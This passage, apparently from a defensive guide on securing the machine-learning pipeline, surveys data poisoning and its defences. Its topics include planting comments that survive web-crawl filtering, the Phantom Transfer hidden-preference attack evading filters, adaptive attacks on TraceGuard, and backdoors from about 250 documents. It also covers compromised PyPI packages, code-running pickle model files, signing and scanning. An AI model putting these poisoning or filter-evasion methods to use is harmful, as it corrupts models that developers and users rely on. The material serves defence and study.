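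Graf and colleagues studied an attacker who uses automated tools to post comments on many websites. They found that removing duplicate documents did not change how many planted comments survived, as expected when each comment sits on a different page. Removing duplicate passages might do more. To test the effect on models, the team used only 40 short texts for each topic, and by a rough count they must have repeated each one a couple of hundred times in the largest model's data, even at the lowest dose. But an attacker could have a language model reword the texts to avoid repetition, and removing repeated passages also removes text such as famous speeches and licence terms.

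Before training, developers also strip web pages down to plain text and discard the poor ones. Graf and colleagues' HalfLife analysis estimates how much planted material gets through all this. It multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page accepts the text) × P(text survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering).

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. The team took archived pages from Common Crawl, replaced real comments with their own and ran the pages through the tools used to build Dolma 3. They didn't post anything on live websites. The planted texts were questions and answers averaging 37.5 words.

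| Stage | Share that gets through | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reached them. An attacker who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents into the dataset. But an attacker can see which pages have comments and skip the rest. A posted comment then has about a 4% chance of surviving (71.9% of 5.5%), so roughly 6,300 comments would be enough.

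These filters do little to detect poison, because they evaluate a page as a whole and a 37-word comment barely changes a page of ordinary length. Pages with planted comments passed at a rate of 5.5%, not far below the 7.2% for pages with their original comments. Since the Dolma 3 tools are public, an attacker could also run pages through them first and post only on those that pass, which could raise the survival rate well above 4%.

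The figure would also be lower because a crawler has to revisit the page after the attacker posts, and many sites have spam protection that an archived page doesn't show. Graf and colleagues tested only one set of filters, and the large AI companies may use different ones. Text planted through automated advertising never reached the dataset because Common Crawl saves pages before the advertisements load.

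Bad data can also enter the training set without having much effect on the finished model. Graf and colleagues used poisoned data to train models to favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When poison made up 0.001% of the tokens, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the attacker's choice 63.7% of the time before instruction training, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction training, the gap shrank to about two percentage points.

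A developer could block this route earlier by having the extraction tool remove comments, or by filtering them separately from the rest of the page. This would discard some of the web's more useful text, since people also answer each other's questions in comments. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted claims about the world remained.

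### Filters that look for poison

A developer can add filters designed to recognise attacks. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested such filters against poisoned data with no visible trigger or suspicious content.

Researchers had a "teacher" model answer the 52,000 everyday prompts of a standard fine-tuning dataset, with hidden instructions to be brief and to feel warmly about a target, such as the United Kingdom. They then deleted every answer that about 100 search patterns or a language model judge flagged as mentioning the target. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching a model to answer briefly. A typical example is a request to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, with the answer "59°". The researchers fine-tuned other models on the data and asked them, in 50 different ways, to name their favourite thing of some kind. Models trained on clean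 answers almost never named the target, while those trained on the poisoned data often did.

The main experiments tested six data-level defences. One removed 10% of the examples at random and served only as a comparison. A word filter and a language-model judge each had a basic version and a fully informed version. The basic versions looked for anything unusual. The fully informed word filter had a clean version of the same dataset to compare against, and the fully informed judge had a description of the target and the method. The sixth defence used another model to paraphrase every answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, named the target after training on the defended data.

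| Target | Random removal | Word filter, basic | Word filter, informed | Judge, basic | Judge, informed | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 74% | 80% | 74% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 86% | 88% | 74% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 10% | 20% | 31% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 54% | 52% | 58% | 56% | 44% |

No filter flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate at which the basic versions flagged clean ones. The same kinds of filter caught every example of an older attack that inserts an odd trigger word. Paraphrasing helped considerably in some cases, cutting the Reagan figure from 78% to 24% for the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, although Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from the strongest defences marginal. Five other defences also failed to stop the attack reliably, including a classifier trained on real samples of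 the poison. It eliminated the effect for Stalin but left the other three targets at 34% to 56%.

The attacker in these experiments had an unusual advantage because every example in the main training sets was poisoned. This resembles buying a whole fine-tuning dataset from one dishonest supplier, or generating it with a compromised model. When the team mixed in clean data, the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number, which is the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had about the same effect as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Limiting any one supplier's share of the data should therefore weaken this attack, even though no filter can identify the poisoned examples. That limit does little against a 250-document backdoor, so a developer worried about both attacks also needs to limit the number of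 examples per contributor.

TraceGuard (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a filter for datasets of images paired with text, has much better results. It is based on the idea that poisoned examples have to push the model in the same direction to have any effect, and that this leaves a pattern across the dataset. For example, the same phrase may appear beside images that otherwise have nothing in common. TraceGuard ranks every example on six measures of such patterns, looks for examples near the top of several rankings, and chooses how many to remove without knowing how many are poisoned.

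Across 19 attack set-ups, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The best competing filter removed 46.9% of the poisoned examples and 23.0% of the clean ones. Attacks on models trained on the filtered data succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 of the 19 set-ups.

Filtering can remove most of the poisoned examples and still fail to stop an attack. TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisoned examples in an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but those it missed were enough for the attack to work, and the success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test, removing all of the poisoned examples lowered the success rate to 1.55%.

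Li and colleagues also tested adaptive attackers, who know how the filter works and design the poison around it. In one attack, splitting the target text between two alternative phrasings cut the share of poison that TraceGuard caught to 12.7%, and the attack's success rate rose from 1.55% to 16.5%. In another, the attacker changed both images and text and got 99% of the poison past the filter, but even with no filter, the disguised poison worked only about 8% of the time, down from 87% before the disguise. Evading a filter can therefore weaken an attack, but how much varies from one attack to another.

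A bigger problem for web-scale data is that TraceGuard can miss small amounts of poison. In Li and colleagues' tests of one attack, it missed the poison at all four rates below 5%. The poison in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest models was thousands of times rarer than that, though the data was of a different kind. TraceGuard also removed 5% to 10% of the examples in datasets that contained no poison, and 20% in one that combined several sources. Nobody has shown that it would work on text alone, or against an attack like Phantom Transfer, which spreads its influence over many short answers that share no obvious phrase.

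### What filtering does to the attacker's odds

Suppose an attack needs 250 surviving documents and the attacker plants 5,000. If each has a 5% chance of surviving the developer's filter, the attacker can expect 250 survivors and has about a one-in-two chance of getting at least that many. If the developer improves the filter so that only 4% survive, the expected number falls to 200. The actual number would usually be within about 14 of that, so the attacker would be very unlikely to reach 250.

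For n planted documents that each survive with probability s, independently of the others, the chance of at least 250 survivors is

P(X ≥ 250) = Σ C(n, k) sᵏ (1 − s)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 250 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents out of n.

| Documents planted | Chance each survives | Expected survivors | Chance of at least 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | 250 | 51% |
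| 5,000 | 4% | 200 | 0.03% |
| 6,500 | 4% | 260 | 75% |

The better filter nearly stops the attack at its original size, but an attacker who plants 1,500 more documents has better odds than at the start. Planting 6,250 in total would bring the chance back to about one half, so cutting survival by a fifth means the attacker must plant a quarter more documents. The filter may burden the developer more than that. If it treats planted and ordinary pages much alike, as the Dolma 3 filters did with comments, the developer also loses about a fifth of the ordinary pages it would otherwise have kept. Filtering of this kind mainly makes the attack more work, and prevents it only if the attacker can't or won't do that work.

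The example assumes that 250 poisoned documents are always enough and 249 never are. Souly and colleagues tried 100 and 250 but nothing in between, so an attack with 200 surviving documents might well succeed. The 0.03% is the chance of reaching 250, which may be much lower than the chance that the attack works. The example also combines numbers from different kinds of poison. The 4% matches Graf and colleagues' result for short, natural-sounding comments, while the 250 comes from long documents full of gibberish, which a quality filter would probably reject more often.

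The other assumption, that planted documents survive filtering independently of one another, favours the attacker. If the documents share a template, one rule may remove them all. In the extreme case, where they all survive or all fail together, the chance of success is 5% before the improvement and 4% after it, however many documents the attacker plants. Attackers can make survival more independent by varying the wording and the websites. Developers gain most from rules that remove many planted documents at once, such as excluding all comments from a platform that lets anyone post without an account.

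## Training: protecting the run and limiting what bad data can do

Careful data collection does little to protect a model if an attacker can tamper with the training run. A run depends on third-party software, keys to data stores and cloud accounts, and settings that several engineers can edit. An attacker who controls any of these can plant a backdoor or copy the unfinished model without having to get malicious data past the filters.

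Ordinary security measures can close most of these routes, but they don't protect against poisoned examples already in the dataset. A developer can change how the model learns so that a few bad examples have less influence on it.

### Securing the run

A developer can run each training job on a freshly set-up machine that holds only approved code, can read only the dataset it needs and has no connection to the internet. Wiping the machine afterwards keeps malware from persisting into the next job. These restrictions are inconvenient because engineers can't install a missing package halfway through a run or follow its progress on an outside website.

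Approved training code typically imports dozens of third-party packages from public registries such as the Python Package Index (PyPI). An attacker who takes over one of these packages can run code on every machine that installs a version the attacker publishes.

This happened on 30 April 2026 to Lightning, a popular package that manages the training of PyTorch models. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* reports that an attacker released versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 within 13 minutes of each other. Importing either version started a hidden process that collected keys to cloud services and to GitHub, where many developers keep their code. The malware could then use those keys to publish infected versions of other projects.

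A lock file would have protected anyone already using Lightning 2.6.1. It lists the exact version and file hash of every package, and the installer rejects anything else. A training job with Lightning locked at 2.6.1 would have installed the same file on 30 April as the day before. In OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), the incident's entry in a public vulnerability database, Lightning's maintainers advise pinning the package to that version.

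Many users don't lock their packages. In March 2026, malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to different language models, were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in that time. By comparing this with LiteLLM's usual traffic, PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest. Users need lock files even for packages from reputable publishers. In November 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's package for building AI agents in about half an hour, as Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*.

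Locking a package's version number without its hash gives weaker protection. Someone with a stolen publishing key could previously add a new file to an old release on PyPI, and an installer looking for that release might have chosen it. According to a July statement that Willison (2026) quotes on his weblog, PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old and knows of nobody who had exploited this weakness. Reading a package's source code isn't enough either. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, notes that LiteLLM's package on PyPI was compromised while its code on GitHub was clean.

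Locked packages still need updates, and an engineer who updated the lock file while the malware was available on 30 April would have locked it in. PyPI therefore suggests waiting, for example three days, before installing any new release. It removed the malicious LiteLLM versions well within that time. Waiting protects a developer only if someone else detects the malware in the meantime. It also delays urgent security fixes unless the developer makes an exception for them.

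If malware gets in anyway, isolation limits what it can do. The Lightning malware needed a JavaScript runtime, which it downloaded from GitHub if the machine didn't have one, and it had to send the stolen keys somewhere. Both steps fail on a machine with no internet connection.

### Keys, approvals and the right to fine-tune

It is less clear how the attacker got into Lightning. The security company Safety, in *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, argues that the evidence fits somebody using valid publishing credentials outside the normal release process. That process publishes Lightning and two sister packages within seconds of each other, but only Lightning received the new versions, and they came from a machine with a different version of Python. The evidence doesn't show where any such credentials came from. When the maintainers last updated their advisory, on 12 May, they said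 the cause was still under investigation.

Short-lived credentials are less useful to a thief than permanent ones, because a key that expires after an hour won't work the next day. A training job can use a key that can only read one dataset and expires when the run ends. Malware on the machine can still use that key during the run, so the key should give access to as little as possible.

Permanent keys are hard to replace securely after a theft. The March attack on LiteLLM began with a compromise of Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua. Aqua had replaced its keys after an earlier breach, but not all at once. The attacker could have used a key that still worked to steal the new ones, according to Aqua's statement in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026).

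A second person should approve changes to the data, the training code and the reward settings, to protect against one dishonest engineer or one stolen account. In reinforcement learning, a program uses the reward settings to score the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. An engineer who added a point for every refund could teach the retailer's assistant to give refunds too readily without changing any training examples. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a policy that requires both a data scientist and a security engineer to approve each new version of a model. The policy also requires a signed record of the data, settings and machines that produced each model.

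Two-person approval fails if one theft gives the attacker both people's credentials. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that when attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October 2026, they used stolen GitHub tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them. The approver needs separate credentials, ideally on a hardware key that malware can't copy. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the October malware used Python's startup hooks. These run whenever Python starts, so installing the package could be enough to trigger the malware, even if no program imported it.

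Far fewer people should be able to fine-tune a model than to use it, because a small fine-tuning dataset can remove refusals or add a backdoor. The retailer could let only two named engineers start fine-tuning jobs, give them read-only access to the base model, and save every result as a new file. An attack or a mistake would then leave the base model intact. If the retailer also let the smaller shops fine-tune the assistant on their own emails, each shop would need its own copy so that one shop's poisoned examples couldn't affect the others.

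### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Partition aggregation spreads the training data over many separate models, so that one poisoned example can reach only one of them. Levine and Feizi (2021) developed it for neural networks in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. Suppose the retailer wants a small classifier that sorts emails into half a dozen categories, such as delivery questions and refund requests. The method has three steps:

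1. Compute a hash of each training email and use it to put the email into one of 1,000 parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part, with the same procedure and the same random settings every time.
3. Show each new email to all 1,000 models and choose the category with the most votes.

The hash depends only on the email, so inserting an email changes only one of the 1,000 parts. An attacker who inserts one email can therefore change at most one vote, even if that email gives them complete control of the model trained on it.

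Suppose 620 models label a new email a delivery question and 180 label it a refund request, while the other 200 votes are scattered over the remaining categories. Let a be the number of votes for the leading category and b the number for the runner-up. The most damaging thing that one inserted example can do is to move a vote from the leader to the runner-up, which shrinks the gap by two. After r insertions, the gap is at least a − b − 2r, so the answer can't change as long as

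r < (a − b) / 2 = (620 − 180) / 2 = 220.

With 219 inserted emails, the leading answer is certain to win. With 220, the worst case is a tie at 400 votes each, which it still wins if the tie-breaking rule favours it. Altering an existing email counts as two changes, because it removes an email from one part and may add one to another. The attacker could therefore alter about 110 emails without changing the answer.

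An adaptive attacker gains nothing by knowing the method, since the guarantee assumes that every inserted example does as much harm as possible. However, the guarantee applies separately to each email. If the models split 510 to 480 on another email, the guarantee covers only about 15 insertions.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from a thousandth of the data. If the retailer has 200,000 labelled emails, each model gets about 200. This may be enough for easy categories, but harder tasks need more examples per model, which means fewer parts and a weaker guarantee. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half of their test images against more than 500 insertions for handwritten digits, but against only nine for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

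The method is poorly suited to large language models. The largest models that Souly and colleagues trained learned from 260 billion tokens, and a thousandth of that would be far too little to produce a comparable model. The operator would also have to run 1,000 models to answer every question. Voting would be difficult because the models might write 1,000 different replies instead of picking from a short list of labels, as classifiers do. They could vote on each word instead, but every word would then need all 1,000 models. Even then, the guarantee in the example would cover fewer than the 250 documents that were enough for a simple backdoor.

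### Limiting the influence of one example

Differential privacy trains one model on all the data and limits how much any single example can affect the result. An ordinary training step changes the model by the average of the adjustments computed from a batch of examples. Differentially private training caps the size of each example's adjustment and adds random noise to the total. The cap keeps an unusual example from changing the model much, and the noise hides most of the influence it still has.

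The formal definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one example. Let M be the training method and S any set of possible outcomes, such as all the trained models that contain a certain backdoor. M has pure differential privacy with parameter ε if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

P(M(D′) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D) is in S).

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. Adding one poisoned example can multiply the probability by at most e^ε, so adding k of them can multiply it by at most e^(kε).

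At ε = 0.1, ten poisoned examples can raise a probability by a factor of at most e^1, or about 2.7. If the clean data had a 1% chance of producing some bad behaviour, the poisoned data has at most a 2.7% chance. For 250 examples the factor is e^25, or about 72 billion. This bound is informative only if the clean data had less than a one in 72 billion chance of producing the behaviour, which no test could establish. The noise might still defeat an attack with 250 examples, but the guarantee is no reason to expect that.

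Differential privacy is better supported as a defence against the extraction of memorised data. In an extraction attack, the attacker gives the model the opening of a training text and gets it to output the rest, which in the retailer's case might include a customer's address. The developer wants to hide only one example or a few, so k is small and the guarantee is strongest.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes an open language model with one billion parameters that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. The guarantee has an ε of 2 and covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Including one sequence in the training data can therefore multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most about 7.4, plus an allowance of about one in ten billion. The researchers gave the model 50 tokens from training documents, checked whether it continued with the next 50, and detected no memorisation.

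Google estimated that VaultGemma was about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Its privacy guarantee weakens when the same fact appears in many sequences, so a customer whose address appears in thirty emails gets less protection than one whose address appears in a single email. VaultGemma's settings also offer no useful guarantee against poisoning, because at ε = 2 the guarantee allows ten poisoned sequences to change the probability of a training outcome by a factor of about 485 million.

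### Training on worst-case inputs

Some attacks alter the finished model's input rather than its training data. An adversarial example is an input, typically an image, changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. The attack comes after deployment, but the developer has to prepare for it during training.

Adversarial training does this by training the model on altered inputs. Let x be an image, y its correct label and w the model's weights. Let L measure how wrong the model is, and let d be a change that alters no pixel by more than r. Training then looks for the weights that solve

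min over w of the average of [ max over d of L(x + d, y; w) ].

The inner part finds the most harmful change the attacker could make to each image, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the error on those altered images. For a large network, developers can only approximate the inner maximum. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use, the program works out which direction to nudge each pixel to increase the error, takes a small step, cuts back any change that exceeds r, and repeats K times. The model then learns from the altered image. With ten repetitions, a training step takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

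Many attacks succeed even against the best-defended models. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that labelled 74% of images correctly under a standard set of attacks, which could change each pixel by about 3% of its range. An ordinary classifier labels almost none correctly under these attacks. Without an attack, the robust classifier scored about 94%, while the best ordinary ones score close to 100%. The researchers predict that larger models and more data would slowly raise accuracy under attack, up to a ceiling of around 90%.

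The stronger the protection, the less accurate the system is on ordinary data. Zhang and colleagues trained a system to find pedestrians in street images. When it was not under attack, it missed 11.3% of pedestrians with no defence, 16.35% after adversarial training with r = 0.02, and 23.65% with r = 0.04. Training also took longer to settle, needing 450 passes through the data at the strongest setting, compared with 290 with no defence.

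The protection covers the kind of change the model saw in training. A larger change, or a different kind, such as a sticker on a road sign, may still fool the model. Text has no close equivalent to a slightly altered pixel, but developers use a similar idea when they train a language model to ignore injected instructions.

### What happens when defences meet

Zhang and colleagues also tested four techniques together on the pedestrian system. Before training, they used CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels, to dilute any poisoned labels. During training, they used adversarial training and early stopping, which ends the run once results on a separate set of images stop improving. After training, they used distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, to make the model more robust.

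The poisoning attack gave each pedestrian's label a 10% chance of moving to another object, such as a tree or a streetlight. The other two attacks altered images after training. FGSM changes every pixel in a single step, while DeepFool searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The table shows the share of reasonably large and visible pedestrians that the system missed, averaged over several limits on false alarms.

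| Attack | No defence | Four techniques together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Poisoned labels | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| FGSM | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepFool | 38.4% | 18.1% |
| Poisoned labels and FGSM | 46.2% | 17.6% |
| Poisoned labels and DeepFool | 52.5% | 18.6% |
| FGSM and DeepFool | 61.4% | 22.8% |

The combination of all four techniques helped most against pairs of attacks. It also did better than its parts at a higher poisoning rate of 15%, where the system missed about 22% of pedestrians with the full combination, 30% with adversarial training and early stopping, 35% with CutMix alone and 40% with distillation alone. In some other tests, however, adversarial training and early stopping matched or beat the full combination, so adding the other two techniques doesn't always help.

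The increase in error without an attack is probably larger than the 1.5 percentage points in the table, because the separate test of adversarial training at the same strength showed an increase of about five. The protected system also took 47 milliseconds per image instead of 39. The input check seems a more likely cause of this slowdown than adversarial training, which is the explanation Zhang and colleagues give. By their own measurement, the check adds 5 to 8 milliseconds, while adversarial training changes the values of the weights and not the number of calculations.

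All these results come from one dataset with 2,975 training images, and from well-known attacks that nobody had redesigned to beat this combination. SecMLOps also includes access controls, approvals and eight staff roles, which the experiment did not measure.

Defences can also interfere with each other. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) ran more than 700 combinations of 11 defences on a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They recorded interference whenever adding a defence changed a measure of accuracy or protection by more than 2%, whether for better or worse. More than 95% of the combinations that included a defence from before or during training showed interference.

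| Combination | Result |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training, then removing backdoors from the finished model | Conflict |
| Adversarial training, then differential privacy at deployment | Conflict |
| Differentially private training, then a robustness method on the finished model | Conflict |
| Removing unusual examples from the data, then adversarial training | Both protections improved |
| Removing unusual examples, then differentially private training | No conflict |
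| Adversarial training, then a robustness method on the finished model | Robustness improved |

Moving a defence to a different stage can therefore remove a conflict. On this evidence, a developer who wants protection from both poisoned data and adversarial examples would do better to clean the data before adversarial training than to repair the model afterwards.

The order of controls within a stage can also matter. Some owners add a watermark to the training data, a set of unusual examples that later helps them prove that a copied model is theirs. When adversarial training followed, the watermark survived much better if the developer filtered out unusual examples before adding it, presumably because the filter would otherwise remove some of the watermark.

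These results may not carry over to other models, or even to other versions of the same defences. Landseer's results matched earlier research on 13 pairs of defences but contradicted it on a few. In one of these, earlier researchers found no conflict between adversarial training and a method for explaining a model's decisions, but they used a different explanation tool and different data. A developer needs to test the exact combination it plans to use, and to remeasure every protection each time it adds another.

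The first obstacle may be getting the defences to run. Sharma and colleagues started with 35 published techniques and found no public code for 11 of them. Of the 20 that had official code and worked on images, six had bugs that the team could not fix. Others needed outdated libraries, so the team ran each defence in its own container with pinned versions of its dependencies. A developer who adds such research code to a training run should pin and isolate it like any other third-party package.

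## Release: verifying model files and protecting the weights

A finished training run leaves a set of files: the weights, a description of the network's structure, a tokenizer that splits text into pieces the model can process, and sometimes program code. An attacker could alter these files before someone loads them, or steal them from the developer. Altered files are the main risk for the retailer, because it downloads its base model from a public repository. Theft is the main risk for a company that has trained an expensive model and keeps it private.

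### Files that run code when loaded

Many models come in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, describe a pickle file as a sequence of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the saved object. Some of these instructions import a function and call it, so an attack takes three steps:

1. The attacker writes a pickle file that names a function for running operating system commands, along with the command to run.
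2. The victim loads the file.
3. Python imports the function and calls it, before the model has answered a single question.

The command runs with the permissions of whoever loads the file. If one of the retailer's engineers loads the file on a laptop that holds cloud keys, the attacker can steal those keys. The rest of the file can contain a working model, so the engineer may notice nothing.

Security researchers have warned about pickle since 2011, but it is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues looked at repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. About 45% of these repositories contained a pickle model.

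The safetensors format removes the third step because it has no instruction for calling a function. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, a file consists of a text header of at most 100 MB that describes the arrays of numbers, followed by the raw numbers. An attacker could still exploit a bug in the software that reads the file. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that an outside review found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. However, the reviewers' report, Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), lists such a flaw in the tool that converts PyTorch files to safetensors. Anyone converting an untrusted pickle file should therefore do it on an isolated machine.

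Projects that convert their models to safetensors often leave the pickle version in the same repository, so the retailer has to set its software to load only safetensors files. The retailer also needs code that describes the network's structure, because a safetensors file contains only the weights. If its software downloads and runs this code from the same stranger's repository, the attacker can use the code to run malicious commands. The retailer can avoid this by choosing a model whose structure is already built into a library it has pinned and checked.

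A text-based format can still be unsafe. Keras, another popular framework, describes a model's structure in JSON, a plain text format, and has a "safe mode" for loading it. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) describes six previously unknown vulnerabilities in Keras and a similar tool called Skops, all of which let a model file run an attacker's code. In one, the text file named a Python function for starting other programs as if it were a network layer, and Keras called the function while building the model. The maintainers have since fixed all six.

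The name "safe mode" may make people less careful. Digregorio and colleagues showed 53 practitioners the code for loading a shared Keras model. Forty-four worried that the file might run code when safe mode was off, but only eight did when it was on.

### What a signature proves

A safe format doesn't show who made the weights. Earlier, the retailer compared its file's digital fingerprint with the one the developer had published. But if the fingerprint is on the same web page as the file, an attacker who takes over the page can replace both. A digital signature prevents this, because the attacker would also need the developer's private key to sign the replacement file.

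Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard way to sign models from the Open Source Security Foundation. It works as follows:

1. The developer computes a hash hᵢ = H(fᵢ) of every file fᵢ in the model.
2. The developer lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, M.
3. The developer uses a private key to compute a signature s = Sign(private key, M) and publishes M and s together in a separate file.
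4. Before loading the model, the user checks that Verify(public key, M, s) succeeds and that the key belongs to the expected developer.
5. The user computes the hashes of the files on their own disk and loads the model only if all of them match the manifest.

Changing even one weight changes a hash, so the last step of verification fails. The manifest lets one signature cover the whole model, including the tokenizer and settings, which an attacker could also alter. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, recommends a separate hash for each file in larger models. A computer can then calculate several hashes at once, and users can check just the files they need.

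If a developer signs a model only at publication, an insider has time after training to swap the file. A user who checks the file only after downloading it could miss a later change on their own disk, so the Coalition advises checking again just before loading. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) also recommend a check whenever one model is used to build another. The retailer should verify the base model before each fine-tuning run, then sign the result with its own key, because fine-tuning changes the weights and the original signature no longer matches.

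The fourth step should check who signed the model as well as whether the signature is valid, because an attacker can validly sign a tampered model with their own key. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to check that a particular IBM identity signed the files. The retailer's rule should likewise name the developers whose signatures it accepts.

A valid signature from the right developer proves that somebody with access to the developer's key signed exactly these files and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't prove that the model has no backdoor, because the developer may unknowingly sign a model that was backdoored by 250 poisoned documents in its training data. A signed pickle file can also still run code when it is loaded. A developer can sign other claims, such as a test score or the datasets used, but the signature only proves who made the claim.

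The Coalition's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model is true only for users who reject every file without a valid signature. If the retailer's software only warns about a missing signature, an attacker can alter the model and delete the signature. The retailer should also specify which version it wants, because an attacker could offer an old, validly signed version with a known flaw.

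Signatures also fail if someone steals the signing key. Sigstore, one of the signing services that the standard supports, uses short-lived certificates, so there is no permanent key to steal. An attacker who takes over the developer's account could still sign files until somebody notices.

### Scanning and trial loading

A user can also look for malicious code in the file itself. A static scanner searches the file for known signs of an attack without loading it. This is quick and safe, but it tends to miss new attack methods and unfamiliar file formats.

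Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded models. With the company's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded files that exploited the six vulnerabilities they had found, several weeks after the details became public. Two malicious Skops files received the overall label "Safe" because none of the scanners supported that format. Another scanner recognised a malicious pickle file with the usual .pkl ending, but not when the researchers changed the ending to .skops. The scanners also labelled harmless Keras models "Unsafe" because they contained custom code.

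A restricted loader permits only functions on an approved list, so it can stop an attack that nobody has seen before. PyTorch's has been on by default since version 2.6. But it also rejects legitimate models that need other functions. In a sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% had at least one model the loader rejected. Some libraries turn the restriction off so that their own models work, which removes the protection for their users.

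Kellas and colleagues' tool, PickleBall, analyses which functions each library's models need and makes a list of allowed functions for that library. In their tests, it loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and stopped all 84 malicious ones. An attacker might still be able to misuse the allowed functions.

The third approach is to load the file on an isolated machine and watch what it does. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called MOAT, which relies on model loading being fairly predictable. A program loading a local file has to read that file and reserve memory, but has no obvious reason to contact a remote server or open a password file.

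The researchers ran about 1,600 models to see which requests each framework normally made to the operating system. They then checked the patterns by hand and listed between four and 21 expected actions for each framework and phase, such as loading a model or making predictions. MOAT's prototype flags any action not on the relevant list, whatever file format or vulnerability the attacker used.

The first of the study's three tests used 31 demonstration attacks based on published research, eight known vulnerabilities and one vulnerability that was not yet public. The researchers turned off the frameworks' own protections and did not adjust the lists to fit the attacks, and MOAT detected all 31.

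The second test used 77,974 model files from Hugging Face. MOAT flagged 23, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious. The study doesn't report a check of the files that MOAT passed, so the number of malicious files it missed is unknown. The researchers also left out 10,815 files that needed additional software. They only loaded the models, so the test would not have revealed an attack triggered by the first question.

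The third test compared MOAT with other tools on 334 models, mostly from Kellas and colleagues' dataset. Digregorio and colleagues relabelled 21 of its malicious models as harmless because they did nothing to the computer. Eighteen of them did little more than print a message, and the other three were broken or incomplete. MOAT's result depends heavily on which labels are used.

| Tool | Method | Harmless models flagged (new labels / old labels) | Malicious models missed (new labels / old labels) |
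|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Static scan | 12.7% / 6.3% | 8.5% / 8.8% |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | One approved list | 42.5% / 37.8% | 0% / 0% |
| PickleBall | Approved list for each library | 26.5% / 20.5% | 0% / 0% |
| ModelTracer | Trial load, looking for suspicious actions | 0.4% / 0.4% | 28.8% / 47.5% |
| MOAT | Trial load, looking for unexpected actions | 0% / 0% | 0% / 26.2% |

The new labels are reasonable for measuring harm, but the old ones may be more useful to someone deciding whether to load a file, because a model that prints a stranger's message can also run other code from that stranger.

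False alarms matter more when there are more files to check. If a fifth of harmless files failed the check, a site with 78,000 of them would block nearly 16,000. The retailer loads perhaps three models a year and can choose another if one is blocked, so it should prefer the restricted loader or, better still, accept only safetensors.

Malware can also hide its malicious behavior when it detects monitoring. Digregorio and colleagues know of no model files that do this, but they don't claim that MOAT would withstand an attacker who tried it.

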